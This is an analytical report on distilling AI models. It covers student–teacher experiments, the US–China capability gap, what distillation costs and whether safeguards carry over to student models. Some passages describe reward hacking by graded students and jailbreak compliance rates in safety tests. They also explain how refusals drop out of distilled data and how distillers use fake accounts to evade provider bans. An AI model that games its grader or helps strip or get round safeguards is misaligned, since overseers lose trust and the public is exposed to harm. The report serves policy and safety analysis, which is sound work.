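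A better teacher doesn't always help. Suppose the teacher's loss improves from 2.0 to 1.9, but g rises from 1 to 1.2 because the student finds the better teacher harder to imitate. With the original data, the student's loss rises from 2.6 to 2.62. Busbridge and colleagues observed this effect in their experiments and call it the capacity gap. As teachers improved, students' predictions differed more from theirs. Beyond some point the students got worse, so the best teacher for a small student was often not the strongest one available.

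The law also implies that if someone has to train a teacher to produce a single student, training the student directly on ordinary text gives a better result for the same computing power. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient until the computing power used reaches a limit, which rises with the student's size, and ordinary training catches up. An unauthorised distiller has this advantage because another company has already trained the teacher.

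These experiments can't predict how much Qwen or Kimi gained from Claude. The students were trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities at every token, whereas a rival laboratory fine-tunes a finished base model on the teacher's text output. Predicting web pages is also a different skill from repairing software. The general pattern still seems likely to hold, because a small model has limited capacity whatever it learns from.

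### Agentic tasks in 2026

Newer experiments concern agentic work, the skill that the accused companies reportedly wanted most. Many use SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model must repair real software projects. A repair counts only if the project's tests then pass.

Copying the teacher can make the student worse at programming. *SWE-OPD* (2026) used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 to teach a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with 5,000 programming tasks. After training on the teacher's complete runs, the student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 57.9% to 54.8%. Its score also fell on a harder version of the test and on one that covers more programming languages.

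Some of the teacher's runs failed or stopped early, and the researchers kept them to match their other method. They expect discarding the failures would have recovered part of the loss. The student's own errors may also have compounded over these long tasks.

Large collections of runs can still produce capable students. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) gathered more than 200,000 runs in nine programming languages, using MiniMax-M2.5 and a Qwen3.5 model as teachers. The students solved up to 61.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified but only 36.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The researchers warn that the students probably inherited their teachers' systematic errors.

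The largest gains came from a method that doesn't train the student. *D-Skill* (2026) turned records of a teacher's work into written instructions, which the student then consulted. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 79.3 on a test of spreadsheet tasks. The instructions raised a much smaller Qwen model's score from 28.0 to 71.7, closing 85% of the gap. Across two agentic tests, two teachers and two students, the share of the gap closed ranged from 83% to 95%.

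This method leaves the student's weights unchanged, so it isn't distillation in the strict sense, but it helps explain why distillation can work quickly on some tasks. Much of the teacher's advantage with spreadsheets must have been know-how that fits in a document and that the student could already follow. The same method closed 75% of the gap between two Claude models on chess puzzles, where the initial gap was smaller.

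| Work | Teacher | Student | What the student received | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT | LLaMA 13B | About 87,000 varied examples | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 |
| Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT | LLaMA 13B | 6,000 examples on similar questions | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 |
| *SWE-OPD* | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | The teacher's complete runs, from 5,000 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 57.9 | 54.8 |
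| *SWE-OPD* | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Supervision of its own runs, from 5,000 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| *D-Skill* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Written instructions | SpreadsheetBench-Verified | 28.0 | 71.7 |
| *D-Skill* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Written instructions | Chess puzzles | 41.2 | 52.5 |

The strongest model is often no better as a teacher than a slightly weaker one. In *SWE-growth* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 51.2%, the highest of the teachers tested, but its student reached only 31.1%. A student taught by a cheaper Qwen3.6 model reached 31.7%. That difference between the students could be chance, but the better teacher clearly brought no large advantage.

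*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) found something similar when it gave teachers privileged information about each programming task before they prepared the training examples. Students of 14 and 32 billion parameters then gained almost as much from a weaker teacher as from a stronger one, with a difference of at most 0.2 percentage points. Good preparation of the examples mattered more than the teacher's own skill at the task. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) calls this quality of the examples "teachability".

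This makes the value of a frontier teacher harder to assess. If an open-weight model can teach a student almost as well as Claude, a ban on using Claude may do little to hinder a distiller. However, the teachers in these comparisons were fairly close in ability. A frontier model may still be much more useful on problems that the weaker teachers can't solve, because those teachers have no correct solutions to pass on.

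### The teacher as a grader

When the teacher in *SWE-OPD* supervised the student's own attempts, the student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.9% to 61.7%, and its scores on the other two tests rose by about two points each. A larger student, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, also improved on all three tests with GLM-5.2 as its teacher.

These gains are real but modest, and all the models were open-weight. A closed model that returns a written grade may give a student less information than an open-weight teacher that can assess every step.

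DeepSeek's training of R1 offers a clue about what grades from a model can improve. To make R1 more helpful, the company had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, then trained a grader on 66,000 of those comparisons. The last stage of R1's training combined such grades with problems whose answers could be checked. During this stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which GPT-4 judges the answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. R1 had already had a great deal of training in mathematics, so it had less left to gain in that subject.

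Another weakness of grading by a model is that a student trained for long enough can learn to give answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw signs of this and used the preference grades only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. A stronger grader would presumably give fewer bad answers high scores, which may be one reason to use Claude as the grader. None of these experiments used a closed frontier model to grade a rival's student, so they can't show how much DeepSeek gained if it did what Anthropic alleges.

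### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and claim that it has made development significantly faster and cheaper. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, similarly calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. He argues that the most valuable capability gained is step-by-step reasoning, which is expensive to develop and in which American laboratories lead.

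Others describe distillation as one method among several. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan presents distillation and efficiency research as ways of coping with a shortage of computing power. One example of efficiency research is storing a model's weights in fewer bits so that it runs on fewer chips. *The Imitation Trap*, an essay in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, credits Chinese laboratories with leading efficiency research and cites DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs. It also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that some laboratories distilled Claude "just to be fast".

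These accounts are partly compatible. A laboratory can save months by buying or taking good training examples and still need its own base model, chips and engineers who can use the data. Reuters stated in a review carried by The Straits Times that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. This is consistent with the experiments, in which a weak base model gained little from ChatGPT's answers.

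But it is still unclear how large distillation's share is. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models to advance their research (Toner 2026, written testimony), but evidence that they do it doesn't show how much they gain. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain is difficult to measure from outside and probably varies by skill and by laboratory.

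The shares of computing power don't show how much distillation contributed either. The same article cites an estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. Some observers infer that distillation must have made up part of the difference, but training more efficiently or concentrating scarce chips on a few models would produce the same result.

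### The gap between American and Chinese models

If distillation were central to Chinese AI development, it would probably affect how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two groups aren't identical. Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models since 2023, and AI Under Heaven puts it at four to six months.

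SCSP uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The figures in SCSP's October 2026 report are approximate readings from a chart, except for the last row, which comes from a separate comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3.

| Date | American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |
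| Mid-2026 | 5 |

The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, K3's 5-point deficit equals about four months of progress, which matches Epoch's estimate for open-weight models. The 9-point gap in November 2025 would equal about seven months.

The gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It had tripled by November, although the agencies allege that the campaigns had been under way since at least late 2024. Distillation alone therefore probably doesn't determine the gap, though without it the Chinese models might have fallen further behind. SCSP itself warns that the convergence doesn't show what caused it and that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

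A constant lag is also ambiguous. A laboratory that trained on each new American model's replies would follow a few months behind, but so would one that read the same published research, hired similar engineers and had fewer chips.

### Public and private tests

Public benchmarks may overstate how close a distilled model has come to its teacher. Developers can prepare for a public test, whose questions are known, but not for a private one. If distillation mostly copies the teacher's performance on familiar problems, the student should do worse on a private test than its public scores suggest.

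Kimi K3 provides one imperfect comparison. Moonshot said only two models were better overall. In a joint evaluation published a week after K3's release, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it significantly less skilled at hacking and cyber defence than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Distillation is only one possible reason. Moonshot may have focused on other skills, and a general ranking can't predict performance in a specialised field. If Moonshot did use Claude as a teacher, Claude's safeguards may have kept the relevant answers out of the training data, as they allegedly did when Zhipu tried to collect solutions from Fable.

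A drop in score from a public to a private test of the same skill would be better evidence, but it could have other explanations. Test questions may have leaked into the pretraining data. A developer may have trained its model on thousands of similar problems without using any teacher. The private test may also be harder or may run the model with unfamiliar tools. An evaluator could not separate these causes without knowing what data the developer used.

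*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in a June letter that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model sooner. No more than seven weeks later, the government evaluators found that K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, still had a clear deficit in cyber skills. Anthropic's claim could still be right, but nobody can check it without an estimate of when those companies would have reached that level without the campaign.

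### The comparison that nobody has published

To find out what a laboratory gained from a teacher, someone would have to train the same student twice with the same computing power, once with the teacher's data and once without. No public study has done this for any of the models in the dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the official disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector either.

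The answer would also depend on what a laboratory used instead of the teacher's data. In an invented example, the laboratory's base model scores 40 on a coding test. It scores 60 after training on Claude's replies, 57 after training on replies from an open-weight model, and 54 after reinforcement learning without a teacher. Claude's replies raise the score by 20 points, but if the laboratory lost access to Claude, it could use the open-weight model and score only 3 points lower. That 3-point difference matters more than the 20-point gain to a government deciding whether to block access.

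DeepSeek's experiment on its 32-billion-parameter model is the nearest published example, because it compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning. It used DeepSeek's own teacher and a fairly small student. A laboratory training a model of frontier size might gain less from distillation, because a large model can learn more without a teacher.

Even the second training run might not be free of the teacher's influence. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used to pretrain V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't deliberately add synthetic data at that stage. If so, the base model had already learned something from OpenAI's models before anyone at DeepSeek chose to distil. An open-weight substitute such as Kimi K2.5 may have the same problem, given the allegations about how Moonshot trained its models.

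The laboratories could run the comparison, and some probably have, because they have limited computing power and need to decide which data to train on. A company that sends Claude millions of requests presumably expects to benefit from them. That is reasonable evidence that the gain is worth the effort, but the gain could still be small if the effort is small, and the company could be wrong about what helps.

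### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly holds a milder version of this view. AI Under Heaven recounts that he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, he reasoned that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

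Gudibande and colleagues also expected the teacher to set a rough upper limit on the student's capability. That is likely when the student only copies the teacher. But students can exceed the limit in several ways, one of which appears in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments. Their formula always adds something to the teacher's loss, yet some of their students finished with a lower loss than their teachers. These were small models predicting text, so the result shows only that the limit isn't absolute.

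A distiller can also select the teacher's best work. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME with a single attempt at each problem and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Training on the most common answers would give a student better examples than the teacher usually produces. The invented start-up also selects for better examples when it asks the teacher again about failed repairs.

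A laboratory that uses several teachers could combine their strengths, as the agencies say the Chinese companies try to do. It could then train the student further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program can check answers to problems the teacher could not have solved, so the teacher's ability no longer limits the student's. This training works less well for writing, advice or research judgement, where there is no reliable check and a model or a person has to grade the student's work.

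None of the agentic experiments described here showed a student surpassing its teacher, although most weren't designed to produce such a student. The two *SWE-growth* students, for instance, trailed the strongest teacher by about 20 points.

Overtaking a model is also easier than overtaking the company that made it. If a laboratory needs four months to collect the model's replies, train on them and release the result, its student could surpass the teacher but still be worse than a newer model from the same company. Distillation can't provide a skill that no available model has shown, so to lead, the laboratory would have to develop such skills with its own research and computing power.

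The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that staying close behind the leading models could become more valuable as AI systems begin to help with AI research, because each distilled generation would help Chinese developers build the next one themselves. It cites MiniMax's own claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its training, though MiniMax doesn't say how much the model helped. The argument also applies to American developers, who have the stronger models first and more computing power to use them with. A follower would gain on them only if its models sped up its research by more than theirs did, or if they slowed down for some other reason.

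## What does distillation cost?

A distiller pays for prompts, the teacher's tokens, access, filtering and training the student, and also for a base model if it doesn't already have one. As a sum:

$$C = C_{\text{prompts}} + N\,(p_{\text{in}}T_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}) + C_{\text{access}} + C_{\text{filter}} + C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{base}}$$

N is the number of exchanges. T_in and T_out are the average numbers of tokens the distiller sends and receives per exchange, and p_in and p_out are the provider's prices per input and output token.

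### The teacher's tokens

Providers charge more for output than for input. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026). Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The first two rows of the table below assume a price of $20 per million output tokens and leave out the cost of input. The columns use Anthropic's February total for three companies and its September total for Alibaba.

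| Assumption for each exchange | 16 million exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 output tokens at $20 per million | $0.3 million | $3 million |
| 10,000 output tokens at $20 per million | $3.2 million | $30 million |
| 10,000 output tokens at $50 per million | $8 million | $76 million |
| 5,000 input and 2,500 output tokens at GPT-5.4's prices | $0.8 million | $7.6 million |
| 10 cents in total | $1.6 million | $15 million |

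The last two rows use measurements from projects that weren't distilling models. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, used roughly 100 million input and 50 million output tokens for about 1,000 tasks of 20 turns each. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, an ordinary GPT-5.4 request cost 10 cents on average. Both totals fall within the range that the $20 assumption gives.

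Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, assumes longer exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and doesn't separate input from output. That gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together in February. At GPT-5.4's prices, 400 billion tokens would cost $1 million if they were all input and $6 million if all output.

Input can still cost more than output in long agentic work, because the customer's software resends the whole conversation at every turn. Suppose a programming task starts with 10,000 tokens of code and takes 40 turns. Each turn adds 3,000 tokens, including 500 that the model writes. By the end, the software has sent about 2.7 million tokens and received 20,000. At GPT-5.4's prices, the input costs $6.85 and the output 30 cents. Providers discount text they recently processed, which can remove much of this cost.

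Providers also bill hidden reasoning as output, so a distiller pays for tokens that it can't read. If the model reasons for 8,000 tokens and answers in 2,000, the distiller pays for 10,000 tokens but can train on only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI and Anthropic charge lawful customers half the list price for requests submitted in batches, according to the cost figures in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). That project spent $1,247 to run 2.3 billion tokens through the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Batch results are delayed, so batches suit a distiller who is collecting answers better than one who needs answers graded during training.

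### What distillers may really pay

Shared subscriptions could be much cheaper than API access. If a subscription costs $200 a month and each account sends 850 requests a day, the average for Alibaba's accounts at their peak, each request costs about 0.8 cents. At that rate, 151 million requests over three months would cost about $1.2 million, compared with $3 million to $30 million at the assumed API price. However, Anthropic hasn't said how many of Alibaba's accounts were subscriptions, and usage limits might keep a subscription well below 850 long requests a day.

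Resellers offer another discount. At 40% of the official price, the $3 to $30 million cost falls to between $1.2 and $12 million, if the reseller delivers the genuine model.

Some distillers may pay almost nothing. According to Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, Anthropic describes networks of fake accounts that run on stolen bank cards and API keys. The cardholder, the key's owner or the provider bears the cost. The table is therefore a better estimate of the replies' market value than of what distillers spend.

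Bans add to the cost of access because the distiller has to replace the accounts it loses. How much they add depends on how many requests an account makes before it is banned. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu used 273 accounts for 770,609 exchanges, or about 2,800 per account. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests, or about 56 each. SCSP's earlier count for Alibaba is 28.8 million exchanges over almost 25,000 accounts, or about 1,150 each.

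If a new account cost $10, accounts would add 0.4 cents to the cost of each Zhipu exchange, 0.9 cents to each Alibaba exchange and 18 cents to each Moonshot exchange. For Moonshot, that could be more than the price of the tokens. Moonshot may have used each account lightly to avoid notice, so its low number of exchanges per account doesn't prove that Anthropic closed the accounts quickly.

Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. At the *Risky-Bench* lengths and GPT-5.4's prices, a usable reply costs 5 cents. If the model refuses nine requests out of ten and the provider bills only the input of those nine, the refusals add 11 cents to each usable reply, roughly tripling its price.

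According to the same article, Anthropic's new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99% and might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. That loss fits poorly with these estimates. Even if Anthropic earned only $10 billion a year, it would lose $500–700 million, whereas Alibaba's campaign would have cost about $120 million if it had continued for a full year at 10,000 output tokens per exchange and $20 per million tokens.

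Stricter checks probably drive away other customers too, including people who use the same resellers for ordinary work. But the difference could also mean that the published counts, which SCSP treats as lower bounds, miss much of the distillation, or that a typical exchange costs more than assumed here.

### Prompts and filtering

Prompts can be free. A distiller can download exam questions, reuse its own customers' requests or have a model write variations on existing tasks. Specialist tasks cost more because someone who knows the subject has to write them and provide a way to check the answers. At an assumed $50 each, 10,000 such tasks would cost $500,000.

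Filtering out bad replies is cheap when a program can check them, as with the start-up's bug repairs. Otherwise another model can check them. GLM-5, a Chinese model, costs $0.60 per million input tokens and $1.92 per million output tokens. Having it read 16 million replies of 10,000 tokens and write a 100-token verdict on each would cost about $100,000.

Interconnects suggests that most distillation is a kind of filtering, in which developers use many tokens from a strong model to refine existing data into a few good examples. A lab that works this way buys far more tokens than it trains on.

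### Training the student

The usual estimate for training is

$$\text{operations} = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

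Training a student with 32 billion active parameters once on 160 billion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 160 billion operations, or about 3 × 10²². If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes about 77 million seconds on one chip, or 21,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $43,000.

Both assumptions are close to figures DeepSeek has published. Its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million GPU-hours for this stage, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. DeepSeek also assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

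Training on a million tokens therefore costs about 27 cents, while buying them from the teacher costs $20. The figure of 160 billion tokens is also generous. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used 20 billion at the comparable stage, although Interconnects describes ten times as many as reasonable.

The next table adds up the costs for a hypothetical laboratory that already has a base model and collects 16 million replies of 10,000 tokens each.

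| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 specialist tasks at $50; the rest free | $500,000 |
| Teacher's tokens | 160 billion output tokens at $20 per million | $3,200,000 |
| Access | 24,000 accounts at $10 | $240,000 |
| Filtering | GLM-5 reads every reply once | $100,000 |
| Student training | Ten runs, nine of them experiments | $430,000 |
| Base model | Already owned | $0 |
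| Total | | $4,470,000 |

The teacher's tokens make up about 70% of the total cost. If the laboratory bought access from a reseller at 40% of the list price, it would need no accounts of its own, and the total would fall to about $2.3 million. These totals exclude salaries and any reinforcement learning.

The laboratory can also spread the cost over several models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the review carried by The Straits Times, that distillation appealed to Chinese developers because they could reuse the results of one expensive query. Alibaba allegedly used Claude's reasoning in three versions of Qwen.

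### Why the comparison with a frontier model flatters distillation

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 16,000 times as many as one run of the 32-billion-parameter student. Such comparisons make distillation look almost free.

Most of the difference from Grok 4 comes from leaving out the compute used to train the base model. If the hypothetical laboratory had to train a base model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, it would need another 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, over 100 times as many as the student's run. With the base model and all ten runs included, Grok 4's total is about 140 times the laboratory's.

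Reinforcement learning would narrow the gap further. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for work related to it, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A distiller can skip some of this work by copying a model that has already had the training. But a laboratory doing its own reinforcement learning has to generate the student's attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, according to Interconnects.

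According to DeepSeek's figures, turning V3 into R1, mostly through reinforcement learning, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, seven times as many as the student's run. Newer models may need much more.

The comparison also ignores failed experiments. A laboratory new to distillation may need more than nine experiments before it finds data that helps its student model. A student with 32 billion active parameters is fairly small compared with a frontier model, so the two totals are not the costs of comparable models.

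### Small projects

The Stanford researchers who made Alpaca in 2023 collected 52,000 instructions and answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them for less than $100, using eight A100 chips for three hours. As in the invented laboratory's bill, the data from the teacher model cost more than the training.

The s1 project of 2025, also led from Stanford, used far fewer examples. Its researchers cut a pool of 59,000 questions to 1,000, collected reasoning traces and answers from a Gemini model, and trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

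That price excludes the cost of training the base model, Qwen, which the s1 researchers could download for free. Alibaba trained this generation of Qwen on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 million GPU-hours, worth nearly $5 million.

In a comparable 2026 experiment with rebuilt reasoning traces, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov sent 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini. If OpenAI billed 5,000 output tokens per question, the 50 million tokens would have cost $750 at the full GPT-5.4 price, and less at the mini price. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes a few GPU-hours per pass. The whole study cost more, because the researchers also had to train the model that wrote the traces and repeat the experiment with several students.

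The hypothetical start-up's costs are similar. Its 60 million tokens would cost at most $900 at GPT-5.4's prices, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for one pass would take about eight GPU-hours. Two engineers' pay for a month would cost far more than either.

For a hobbyist, even the cost of tokens may matter. *BRIDGE* (2025), a method for student models of up to a billion parameters, strictly limits requests to the teacher and chooses which examples to send within that limit. It treats local computing as effectively free, which is reasonable for a model small enough to train on hardware the hobbyist already owns.

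### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025, reports that DeepSeek had trained a model for about $6 million made technology shares fall. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining accounted for almost all of it, while the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. DeepSeek said the total excluded its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

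Just Security, like many others, gives this figure as the cost of R1, but it is the cost of V3, the model R1 started from. DeepSeek later valued the extra training for R1 at about $294,000. Together the two come to $5.9 million, so the mistake hardly changes the total, but it hides how little of the money went on the reasoning skills that made R1 famous.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek allegedly acquired by distillation. The figure does leave out that cost, but how much the omission matters depends on what "true cost" means.

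DeepSeek probably paid a modest amount for the replies. A million replies of 10,000 tokens would have cost $200,000 at $20 per million tokens, which is less than 4% of the published figure. It would have taken 28 million such replies to cost as much as that figure. The agencies don't say how many DeepSeek collected.

If the agencies mean what American companies spent developing the skills that DeepSeek copied, the amount could be far larger. That would be a fair measure of what DeepSeek avoided spending, but it was not part of what DeepSeek spent.

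Some of the other costs left out of DeepSeek's published $5.6 million figure are easier to estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, buying them would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, before salaries and failed experiments. The $5.6 million is a plausible price for renting the chips for one successful run, and DeepSeek described it as roughly that. Comparing it with an American company's whole research budget was misleading whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

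### Do scarce chips limit distillers?

Anthropic argued in February that US export controls restrict distillation as well as ordinary training, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The figures above support this for only some stages of distillation.

Collecting the replies takes almost no computing power on the distiller's side, because the teacher runs on the provider's chips. Fine-tuning takes only a little more. A laboratory with 1,000 chips could finish one run of 21,000 GPU-hours in less than a day, and all ten runs in nine days. Export controls would have to be extremely tight to prevent that.

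Chips matter much more for training the base model and for reinforcement learning, even when the teacher model does the grading. A laboratory short of chips could therefore collect more replies and grades than it could use well. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's argument.

A shortage of chips also makes distillation more attractive. Interconnects describes laboratories that have more money than they can spend on computing power because they can't get the chips. An API lets them pay for work done on somebody else's chips. Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have freed some of their own hardware when they allegedly sent customers' requests to Claude.

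No one knows exactly how scarce the chips are. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, while the Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security implies about five times. Chinese laboratories also use chips outside China. According to Just Security, some rent them through cloud companies in third countries or physically carry training data to clusters in Southeast Asia. It also reports that a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

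Export controls thus probably reduce what a Chinese laboratory can do with a teacher model's replies, while giving it more reason to collect them. Anthropic mentions only the first effect. Which effect is larger depends on how well distillation substitutes for a laboratory's own reinforcement learning, and nobody has published an experiment that measures this.

### Budgets by type of distiller

Lack of money rarely stops a large distiller. Even Chinese laboratories with modest incomes could probably find $4.5 million, although 80,000 Hours notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The budgets below are rough judgements based on the prices and examples above. Each covers one project and excludes the cost of the base model.

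| Distiller | Likely budget | Largest expense | What limits it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory barred from the service | $1 million to $75 million, plus reinforcement learning | Teacher's tokens, unless it does a lot of reinforcement learning | Chips; accounts, if the provider detects them quickly |
| Rival with lawful access | Similar, at list or batch prices | Teacher's tokens | The provider's permission |
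| Small firm or academic | $1,000 to $100,000 | Staff time | Good prompts and reliable checks |
| Hobbyist | Nothing to $1,000 | Teacher's tokens | The number of requests, and the size of model they can train |
| Malicious user | $100 to $50,000 | Accounts, or access through a reseller | Finding a teacher that will answer |
| State | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Chips and staff | Access to models open only to selected users |
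| Insider at the provider | Almost nothing for the data | Student training, which the buyer pays for | Getting the data out unnoticed |

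## Can a distiller obtain a dangerous capability without its safeguards?

Distillation could give malicious users a dangerous capability in two ways. A laboratory could distil general ability, such as programming, and release a student with weaker safeguards than its teacher, perhaps with open weights. Or a malicious user could collect just enough data to copy one dangerous skill and keep the resulting model private.

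### Why safeguards may not reach the student

A provider trains its model to refuse some requests, runs separate filters that check requests and replies, and sets account rules for who may use the service. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the trained refusals "model-level" safeguards and the filters "system-level" ones.

The provider's filters and account rules stay on its own computers, so a student cannot inherit them. A student could learn to refuse, because refusals are text like any other reply, but only if its training data contains them. A distiller who collects bug repairs rarely receives a refusal, and discards any that arrive along with the bad repairs because they fail the tests. If a teacher refuses 500 of 100,000 requests, the student learns from at most 99,500 helpful replies and no refusals after filtering.

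A distiller can also copy restrictions on purpose. DeepSeek allegedly did this by asking Claude for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. The student's developer can also train it to refuse requests, or add filters. Distillation therefore leaves the developer to decide how much safety work to do.

In February, Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, but it published no tests of this. In September, it said its own research had found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, though it gave no figures.

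### Safety tests of the alleged students

Several evaluators have tested models from the accused companies. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the results for jailbreaks, prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. In July 2026, CAISI assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and, with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the joint test.

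The results for two newer models come from private testers. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. In the table below, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

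| Model | Response to dangerous requests | Hacking skill | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Complied in 95–100% of tests with public jailbreaks; US models complied in 5–12% | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | TechRepublic, NIST |
| GLM-5.2 | Refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks | About level with Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI |
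| Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the best US models reached 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Refused none of the offensive tasks | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once | The Straits Times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Refused no question on safety grounds | Highest score of any open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' cyber tests | Colville |

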